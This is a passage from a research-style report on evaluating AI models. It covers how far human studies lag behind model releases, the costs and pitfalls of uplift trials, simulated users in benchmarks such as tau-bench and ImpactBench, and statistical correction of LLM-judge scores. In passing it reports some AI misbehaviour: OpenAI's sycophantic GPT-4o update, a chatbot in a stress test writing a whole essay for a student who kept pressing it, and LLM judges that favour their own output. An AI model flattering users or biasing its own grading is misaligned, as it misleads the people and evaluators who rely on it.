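Benchmark results can be ready before the public has the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published Claude Fable 5's scores on ten benchmarks on the model's launch day, 9 June 2026, because Anthropic had given the firm early access. Small teams can also test models quickly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) notes that models are "easier to recruit and schedule than people" and describes tests built from fixed messages and short scoring rules, which one person can run and repeat on the next release.

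### How old the tested models are

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the delay between model releases and published studies across medicine. They collected 11,628 records on language models from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. Only 84 were randomised controlled trials. They could calculate the delay for 5,775 records, counting from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication.

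The average gap rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about eighteen in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a model gets a month older every month once its developer stops updating it. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached about 33 months, so they were moving to newer models, but too slowly to keep the gap from growing.

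The delay was much longer for the most rigorous studies. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the choice of older models rather than the length of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs, but 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Across all designs, the most common older choice was GPT-3.5 or an unspecified "ChatGPT".

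This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. If a team chose GPT-3.5 while it was current but took two years to publish, these figures would count it as having tested a discontinued model. The delay would then be attributed to the choice of model, even though the long trial caused it.

The measure also seems to understate the delay for studies of active model families. The median delay for GPT-4 was only one quarter, although the first GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a study that named only "GPT-4" was probably assigned the date of a later version. A trial that used the 2023 version and appeared in 2025 could look almost up to date. Only half of the trials that named a model specified the version, so readers often can't correct the date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison of active families is based on just 22 trials.

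The choice of model and the time needed to run and publish a study probably both contribute to the lag. In the imaginary trial, fixing the model in January instead of April accounts for 11 of the 30 months, and running and publishing the study accounts for the other 19. Researchers in education, law and programming, like those in medicine, commonly test models well behind the best available.

These figures measure how far studies lag behind the newest model, not whether their results are correct. A well-run trial of a two-year-old model may be right about whether nurses read computer warnings, while a preprint about last month's model may be badly designed. The model's age becomes a problem when an abstract reports what "AI" can do and readers assume this means the AI now on sale.

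### The price of repeating a study

To keep a result current, researchers would have to repeat the study for each new model. In the Oxford trial, fewer than 44.2% of chatbot users chose the right course of action. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 44% to 50%. The number of people needed in each arm, or group, to detect this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

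where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With 0.44 and 0.50, the formula gives about 1,080 people per arm. A rise of only three points would take about 4,300.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. This replaces 1.96 with 2.81 in the formula and raises the required sample size further, to about 1,840 per arm.

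Testing OpenAI's eight releases between August 2025 and November 2026 would require eight new study arms, or 8,640 people at the usual significance level. In practice it might require twice as many, because researchers would have to test the old model again alongside each new one. If they instead compared this year's users of the new model with last year's users of the old one, people's growing experience with chatbots could explain the difference.

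The table assumes that online workers are paid $12 an hour for 15 minutes of work, close to what the Oxford participants received, and that professionals are paid $150 for an hour, the rate in METR's first trial of programmers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running all ten benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' index cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Fable 5.

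| | One release | Eight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, new model only | $3,240 | $25,920 |
| Online workers, old and new model | $6,480 | $51,840 |
| Professionals, new model only | $162,000 | $1,296,000 |
| Professionals, old and new model | $324,000 | $2,592,000 |
| Benchmark index, at the two reported costs | $4,970–$9,940 | $39,760–$79,520 |

Paying online workers costs about as much as running the benchmarks on an expensive model, so participant pay can't be the main reason that studies of the general public fall behind. The table leaves out the waiting time and the staff needed to recruit participants, watch for problems and analyse the conversations for every release. For studies with professionals, pay alone is a serious obstacle, and a researcher may not be able to find 1,080 willing specialists every two months at any price.

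The comparison also understates the relative cost of the human study, because the benchmark budget covers ten tests, while the human sample is only large enough for one outcome. Many models are also far cheaper to test. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of one benchmark task at $3.25 for Fable 5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Benchmarks need maintenance too. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch and 60 a week later, after the firm upgraded three tests, dropped one that no longer separated the best models, and changed the weights. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and 57 on the firm's later page about the model. Anyone who compared scores from different dates could mistake a change in the index for progress.

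Running older models on the new version only partly repairs such a break. *Low-Cost Assays* points out that companies change models and settings without notice, so an old model may no longer behave as it did at release. Researchers who work with people can't make even a partial repair of this kind, because they can't recruit users with the previous year's experience and expectations.

### What practitioners told RAND

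Many of the practical difficulties of running human studies never appear in published papers. To learn about them, Paskov, Wei and colleagues approached 53 experts for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance.

The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials with an AI group and a control group. Six concerned biology or biological risk, and others covered topics such as cybersecurity, medicine and software engineering. The number of participants ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

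A study of 110 people split equally into two groups could reliably detect a rise in success rate from 44% to about 70%, but not from 44% to 50%. Researchers can get more from a small sample if each person does many tasks or if they measure something finer than success or failure. Even so, a typical study in this set could show that AI makes a large difference, but would have little chance of distinguishing one model from its successor.

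#### Models that change during the study

One expert was planning a cybersecurity experiment around publicly available models that could run code. Before the experiment was complete, the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If such a change comes halfway through a three-month study, the early and late participants will have used different systems.

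If a new version reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time during the study, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If some participants get the new version before others, the researchers may also mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

Researchers can reduce the risk by using a model snapshot, but *Version Drift*, an online essay about outdated evaluations, points out that a company can still change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools around an unchanged model. A model can also become unavailable, as Artificial Analysis noted of Fable 5 on 16 June 2026, a week after its launch. A trial that had started with Fable 5 on launch day would have had to stop or switch models.

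#### Control groups that already use AI

A trial needs a control group without the AI system, but its members can open a chatbot in another tab. One expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients would have difficulty getting the drug. Suppose the true rates are 44% without AI and 50% with it, and a fifth of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the treatment group. The measured difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, and the researchers need about 1,690 people per arm instead of 1,080.

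Even if researchers ban all AI from the control group, they still have to decide what that group should use instead. Programmers had software that completed their code long before chatbots, and many ordinary programs now include AI. Comparing AI with no help at all would exaggerate its benefit for anyone who already has such tools. But if researchers update the control group's tools each year, the measured benefit can shrink while the AI keeps improving. One expert compared this to the frog that does not notice the water heating up, because small gains over a rising baseline can hide a large total change.

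METR had a related problem in its follow-up trial, when programmers became unwilling to do their own work without AI. Paskov and colleagues finished their interviews as that trial was starting, so their list probably understates how hard it has become to recruit a control group.

#### Users who get better with practice

An expert at an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from a model, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial that recruits beginners could therefore make a model seem useless when the participants only need practice. Chance differences in experience between the groups can also distort a small trial's result.

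Experience also changes what people can do. If researchers repeat a study six months later and find better results, the model may have improved, the users may have become more skilled, or both. This matters especially for safety decisions because, as another expert noted, a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what people will be able to do with it after several years of practice. A trial held before release measures only what they can do at that point.

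Participants also know whether they are using an AI system. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in. Human studies of AI have no equivalent, so some of the measured effect may come from people's expectations of AI, which can change between studies.

#### Spillover between participants

In a class or an office, participants with AI may share its answers, or techniques they learned from it, with people in the control group. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and distinguish it from contamination, in which the control group uses the forbidden system directly. Both usually make the AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can separate the groups or give the control group computers that block AI sites, but either measure makes the study less like ordinary work.

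Human studies face a tradeoff between context and continuity. A study that follows people through months of ordinary work records more of the context, but it gives companies more time to change the model and participants more time to talk to each other. A one-hour laboratory task avoids most of these problems and is easier to repeat, but it shows much less about how people work.

#### Results that nobody can rerun

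Journal reviewers sometimes ask why a team did not test another model. This can be a reasonable request for a benchmark, but one expert explained that a study with people would have to recruit a new group of participants. Researchers also accept substitutes for the people they most want to study. A team interested in lawyers recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive, and nobody can recruit the criminals whose abilities matter in a study of misuse.

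Secrecy makes it even harder to repeat a study on the next model, because another team needs to know how the first team ran it. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. For others, the developer's public report can leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

The interviews do not show how often each difficulty ruins a study. Paskov and colleagues recruited experts partly through other experts' recommendations. Of the 16 experts, 14 worked at American institutions and only one came from an AI company. Companies that can randomise access for their own users may find it much easier to keep up with model releases.

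### Which findings expire

A common defence of slow research is that people change less than models do, so findings about people should last longer. *Version Drift* uses the term "half-life" for how long an evaluation stays useful. The essay applies the term to software, and argues that results for a fixed model with fixed instructions stay useful for longer than results for a consumer app with live search and frequent updates. The term can also apply to each finding in a single study.

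Success rates are likely to go out of date quickly because they depend directly on the model. One model's lead over another is likely to as well, since replacing either model can remove it. The estimated effect of AI on programmers changed from a slowdown in METR's first trial to a speedup in its second, although METR did not trust the second result.

A study's findings about what users leave out of their first message may stay valid longer than its findings about how much information the model has by the end of the conversation. In the Oxford trial, 16 of the 30 first messages that Bean and colleagues read were incomplete. People write the first message before the model has responded, so a better model can't directly improve it. It can only improve the rest of the conversation, by asking for the missing information.

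Some evidence suggests that findings about people can still hold when the technology changes. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that people's opinions of an AI system were a poor guide to how much it helped them. Four years later, *The RealHumanEval* found the same pattern among programmers using language models. The two studies used different tasks, so the second is not a proper replication of the first.

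Other findings about people have changed quickly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that Arena's voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, even when the models stayed the same. People's first messages could also change as they learn what information a chatbot needs. Someone using an app that can read their medical records might not need to mention an old diagnosis.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used old ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection to study failures that users give no sign of noticing. The researchers also wanted to know whether better models would still fail in these ways. They found no comparable public conversations with the newest models, so they gave users' messages from the old conversations to four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The mix of failures was broadly similar across the four.

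This is weak evidence that the failures last. Each model answered a single message, so failures that develop over a conversation could hardly appear. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, also labelled the failures. Most importantly, the users' messages were fixed in advance, so the experiment can show how newer models respond to what people used to write, but not whether people now write differently.

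A better test would repeat the Oxford trial with new participants and randomly assign them to an old or a current model. Llama 3 would be a convenient old model, because anyone who has kept its files can still run the same version. The researchers would need to measure each step of the conversation separately, because they could not tell from a single success rate which step had changed.

| Finding | What could make it expire | Evidence that it has lasted |
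|---|---|---|
| Share of users who choose the right action | A better model | New participants do equally well with the old and current models |
| What people leave out of the first message | Experience, or apps that read records | New users of Llama 3 leave out as much as users did in 2024 |
| What is still missing at the end | Models that ask better questions | As much is missing with the current model as with Llama 3 |
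| Failure to pick the right suggestion | Shorter or better-ranked answers | Users overlook correct suggestions equally often with both models |

Comparing the two groups of new participants would show the effect of the model. Comparing new users of Llama 3 with those from 2024 would show how users had changed, though less reliably, because nobody can randomly assign people to a year. The new team would have to recruit the same way and use the same scenarios and chat window.

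Researchers could do part of this work without new participants. A share of 16 in 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 71%, so a later study could find quite a different share even if nothing had changed. Checking 400 of the Oxford trial's roughly 1,800 chatbot conversations for missing information would narrow the interval to about five points either way, which would give later studies a usable baseline.

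## Simulated users in place of participants

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person in a test conversation. If simulated users could replace human participants, repeating a study for every release would be much easier, because a developer can run thousands of these conversations on the day a model is ready. A simulated user can also answer questions from the model being tested, which isn't possible in a test built from old logs.

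### How a simulated conversation works

Tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests AI agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. In each task, the user simulator receives a persona and a goal that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if no keyboard is suitable. The simulator writes an opening message, and the agent replies, looking up or changing orders in a database if necessary. A program then sends the conversation so far back to the simulator, which writes the next message. This continues until the simulator sends a stop signal or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

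In tau-bench, a program grades each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer the required information. Other conversations, such as one about a quarrel with a sister, have no correct final state, so researchers have an LLM judge the transcript using a definition of the behaviour they are looking for.

Errors can enter at each stage. *Measurement Without Validity* offers a rough model in which the losses multiply. In its example, a test that loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judging keeps at most 42%. Nobody can measure validity this precisely, so the arithmetic only illustrates how three tolerable errors can combine to produce a bad test.

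### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Everyone talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with that agent.

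| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in complete sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. An agent rarely has to work out what such a helpful customer means. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

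To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues scored each feature of their behaviour as

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Their overall index averages the scores for four kinds of behaviour with two more, for how well the agent's success rates and the simulator's ratings match those from people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

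A simulator can write unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rates. GPT-4o did poorly on style, but the agent's success rate with it differed from its success rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with a difference of 8.1 points between groups of people. A developer who only needs a success rate may therefore tolerate some unnatural writing.

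Simulators were worse at rating the agent. After each conversation, people and models filled in the same survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of only two points, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it marked the task as completed slightly less often than people did.

People also rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's own scoring program had marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program misses much of what users value. But customers can't see the shop's records, so some may have rated a conversation a success even though the agent had got a product exchange wrong.

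The researchers tried to make one simulator, GPT-5-mini, more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The comparison may understate how much simulated users differ from real customers. An LLM judge screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant seemed to play the role badly or answer the survey carelessly. This probably improved the data, but it may also have removed some of the confused and impatient people whom simulators fail to imitate. The remaining participants were also playing a role and had no purchase of their own at stake.

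### Which people a simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used tau-bench's shopping tasks to study how results depend on the simulator and on the people it stands in for. They first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator between releases could therefore report a nine-point improvement in an agent it hadn't changed. The researchers could not rule out that the tasks were in the newer simulator's training data. Keeping an old simulator isn't always possible. They considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it had been withdrawn.

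The study then gave people 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the number of times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero for the hardest tasks to five for the easiest. The agent's overall success rate was 50.0% with the simulator and 45.2% with participants in the United States, but the rates differed more at some levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where its simulated rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The calibration error, which is the average size of these gaps across the levels, was 15.1 points.

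Part of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because a task that fails five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task with k successes in five runs would have an expected rate of (k + 1)/7, and sorting tasks by their number of successes would by itself produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points. This doesn't explain the shortfall at the 60% level, though, where the expected rate would be 57%.

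It also can't explain differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated runs. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

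The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The first group were all White and the second all Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Still, a developer who tested only with the simulator would not have learned that the agent served one group worse.

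Giving the simulator a nationality did not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers added a typical first name and a large city to the persona, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients in their trial of health advice. Each simulated patient received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants. There were 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot.

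Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The chatbots alone named one in 94.9% of cases, and real users in fewer than 34.5%, so the simulation reproduced more than half of the drop in accuracy that came from adding a user. Simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the chatbots alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the drop on that task.

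The simulation was worse at showing which scenarios cause trouble, which a developer would also want to know. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, GPT-4o's real users scored only about 10 points higher at choosing a course of action. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, so ten copies of the same model provided little more information than one participant. Running a thousand more would shrink the margin of error around the simulator's score but would not make that score a better estimate of how people would do.

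### Training a simulator on real conversations

Training on real conversations might produce realistic simulated users if instructions alone don't. Chang and colleagues tested this with ChatBench, their collection of conversations about exam questions. Their simulator, a version of GPT-4o, received a question and wrote a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, the simulator either wrote another message or chose an answer and stopped.

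The researchers fine-tuned the simulator (gave an already trained model further training) on conversations about 237 of the questions. From each conversation they made one training example for every message the person wrote and one for the person's final answer. They then tested the simulator on the other 159 questions, running ten new conversations per question with each chatbot. The table shows the correlation between each method's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of real people using the same chatbot.

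| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, answering in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. Before fine-tuning, the simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make, and it predicted people's results less well than a test with no user. After fine-tuning, it predicted them clearly better than that test for GPT-4o. For Llama the advantage was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance with 124 usable questions.

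Four of the 31 simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues had also been trained to imitate users or human conversation, but on other material. They did worse than most of the general models, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They were also much smaller than the leading models, so their training may not be the cause. Still, the simulator that did well, from Chang and colleagues, was trained on data from people doing the same kind of task with the same chatbots. Collecting that data required a study with human participants, which simulators are meant to replace.

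### ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test whether chatbots behave in ways that support or undermine people's wellbeing. The benchmark, published in October, has 809 metrics drawn from 26 sources, each describing one behaviour. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging a user to reflect, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as encouraging social isolation.

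In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course, asks the chatbot to choose, and mentions in the third message that enrolment closes soon. The test is whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh their own interests. Each of the 809 metrics has three such scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. With ten chatbots, this makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. Testing one more chatbot requires 4,854 conversations, which would take human participants about 800 hours at ten minutes each.

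Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six messages, with secret instructions to push the chatbot towards failing. It writes a private plan before each message, and a program adds a few typing errors to the messages. GPT-5.6 Luna then receives the transcript and the definition of the behaviour and judges whether it occurred.

The chatbots displayed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a whole essay for a simulated student who had a deadline and kept pressing it for help. These figures come from stress tests, so they don't estimate how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use.

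To check the judge, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to review conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, compared with about half expected from guessing. Only four metrics, with nine conversations each, had enough reviewers for a majority verdict. If the figure covers just those 36 conversations, it represents 30 agreements and has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. The experts also doubted some of the tests. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations tested their metric properly, they answered yes 20 times, unsure ten times and no three times.

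The choice of judge is another reason for doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second on both kinds of metric, and Luna judged every conversation, including its own. Hardt's warning about judges that favour their own output applies here, and *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that LLM judges also favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. The two models may have behaved best, and scoring the same transcripts with another company's judge would be an easy way to check.

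### From a transcript to an effect on a person

Even perfect agreement between the judge and the experts would have shown only what the chatbot did. The student is simulated and takes no exam, so ImpactBench can't measure whether getting a finished essay leaves a real student knowing less. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics proxies and say that passing a test of support for independence doesn't show that users become more independent.

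In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, users grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots than to unfriendly ones, with no measurable difference in emotional health. A judge could have recognised the relationship-seeking chatbots from a few transcripts, but measuring their effects on users took a month with real people. Someone who had only the transcripts might have predicted the attachment and been wrong about emotional health.

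Agreement between raters also can't make up for a bad simulation. *Measurement Without Validity* points out that if a simulator misrepresents speakers of a dialect, raters can agree perfectly about the resulting conversations and still learn little about how the agent treats those speakers. The paper also found that 26 of the 55 papers it examined on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. Its author chose those papers by hand, so the share may not hold for the field.

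### Where simulation is good enough

Simulated users are easiest to justify when piloting a study. A few hundred simulated conversations can reveal ambiguous instructions or a scoring program that rejects correct answers before researchers pay any participants. Researchers also need to check the simulator. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues audited theirs and found that it had broken the rules for handling task information, so they used the affected results only for diagnosis.

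Developers can also reasonably use simulated users to look for faults. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a dangerous headache to lie down, it has still made a mistake, and fixing it is useful if a real patient might write something similar. Finding no faults gives much less assurance about how the chatbot will perform with real people, because their conversations can fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, which more often happened because the user misunderstood the task or only partly followed it. An agent could do more to prevent such failures, but simulated customers give its developer fewer examples of them.

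Using simulated users to rank models is harder to justify. Simulated customers usually supply details without being asked, so an agent that asks good questions benefits less than it would with people. This can change the ranking, whereas a simulator that helped every agent equally would raise all the scores without changing their order. The two tau-bench studies can't show how much this matters, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Until someone has done this for a given kind of task, a small lead in simulation is weak evidence of a lead with users.

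### The next generation of models and users

Calibration would save the most work if a simulator fitted to people once could then test several generations of models. None of these studies tested that. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that five simulators ranked in largely the same order of realism. But they compared the new conversations with the earlier human conversations with GPT-5.2, so they could not tell whether people would have behaved differently with Gemini.

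A fitted simulator is likely to go out of date. The ChatBench simulator was trained on people's conversations with GPT-4o and a small Llama model. If newer chatbots ask more follow-up questions, as OpenAI says its own do, the simulator will have few examples of how people answer them. Users change as well. Arena's voters became harder to please within about a year even when the models stayed the same, and a simulator trained on the first year's users would not have reflected this.

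Chang and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations with both chatbots and held back only questions, so they did not test whether it works for a chatbot it wasn't trained on. Researchers could test this in part with the existing data, by training the simulator on conversations with Llama alone and measuring how well it predicts the accuracy of people using GPT-4o. If the correlation fell back towards the 0.49 that the chatbot alone achieves, developers would have to collect new human conversations for each major model. If it stayed near 0.63, they could reuse a simulator with more confidence, though only until users' habits changed.

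## Designs that combine human studies and benchmarks

Simulated users can't yet replace human participants, so evaluators have to learn as much as they can from limited human evidence. A mixed-methods design combines quantitative and qualitative evidence, which in AI evaluation often includes automated tests. Researchers can work in sequence, using interviews or fieldwork to decide what a benchmark should test. They can work in parallel, collecting scores and observations in one study and using each to interpret the other. They can also combine the evidence statistically, using a small human sample to correct a large automated one.

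### From complaints and interviews to a benchmark

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, argue that exploratory work should come before benchmarks. They compare AI evaluation with user experience research, where nobody would install analytics on a product that doesn't exist yet. They consider red teaming a good starting point because it generates ideas about what can go wrong, and think benchmarks become useful once a team knows what it needs to measure. Chowdhury has founded a company that builds evaluation infrastructure, and the company would benefit if developers agreed with this argument.

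In 2025, complaints about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update led the company to promise tests for sycophancy, which it can run on every later version without waiting for more complaints. OpenAI arrived at this order, with people's reports first and tests second, by accident. *Humanity's First Exam* followed it deliberately by turning failures posted on social media into questions.

Users complain only about the problems they notice. Fieldwork can find others. In Aristidou's account, for example, radiology staff lost time fitting an AI system's output to hospital reporting standards. A developer could turn that finding into an automated test of whether a report meets the standards. But if the next model caused a different delay, perhaps by writing reports that were too long, it would still score well on the test, and finding the delay would require more fieldwork at the hospital.

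Interviews take so much time that many studies include only a few dozen people. Anthropic has used its Claude models as interviewers to get around this limit, and in December 2025 it reported on 1,250 such interviews with professionals about their work with AI. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, and it can talk to hundreds of people at once. But people who dislike AI may refuse to take part, and researchers will probably need another model to sort so many transcripts. Interviewing more people also doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs. The developers in METR's study wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, and a thousand similar developers might have told an interviewer the same thing.

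### Scores and observations from the same study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study with a parallel design. The researchers asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of biological laboratory work to carry out a routine three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five randomly chosen participants could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The researchers recorded who completed each stage and watched how people worked.

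On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The observations were more informative. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test of biology would probably not have revealed the mistaken instructions or the delays.

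Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical power. This makes sense for finding out how AI helps or hinders people. But a company deciding whether to release a model may also need to know how much the model helps, and a study of ten people is too small to show that.

Researchers can combine human studies and benchmarks in a larger study if they keep the transcripts. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the Oxford trial of health advice to find where accuracy fell. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the doctors' full case descriptions, 83% with single messages written by participants, and 64% in conversations of several turns. Participants named a relevant condition only 34% of the time.

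The first two steps account for 31 points of the fall. A better benchmark could include them by using realistic messages and conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the answer, which researchers can measure only by studying people. The split is approximate because the size of the first two losses depends on the order in which researchers calculate them, and the 64% is somewhat below the average of about 69% implied by the trial's figures.

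Raman and colleagues want benchmark makers to publish a card that lists such assumptions. It would record who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold for its own patients.

### Correcting automated scores with human ones

Suppose an LLM judge marks 10,000 of a health chatbot's conversations and passes 78% of them. Doctors mark another 400, chosen at random, and pass 70%. The judge passes 77% of the same 400, which is 7 points more than the doctors. Subtracting those 7 points from 78% gives an estimated 71% of conversations that doctors would pass.

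Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. Let f be the automated score and Y the human score. There are N cases with only an automated score and n cases with both. The estimate is

mean of f over the N cases + mean of (Y − f) over the n cases

If both samples come at random from the same population, the judge's average error cancels out, and the expected value is the true human average. This holds even for a bad judge. The variance of the estimate is

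var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

When N is very large, only the second term matters. It depends on how much the judge's error varies from case to case, not on its average size, so a judge that always gave one mark too many would not increase this term.

A judge whose errors vary a lot can make the estimate less precise than the human scores alone. If human and automated scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, then var(Y − f) is 2(1 − r) times var(Y). At r = 0.45, this is 10% more than var(Y). Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the automated scores a weight, λ:

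mean of Y over the n cases + λ × (mean of f over the N cases − mean of f over the n cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For a very large N, the variance is

[var(Y) − 2λ cov(Y, f) + λ² var(f)] / n

This is smallest when λ = cov(Y, f)/var(f). Putting that value back into the formula gives

(1 − r²) × var(Y)/n

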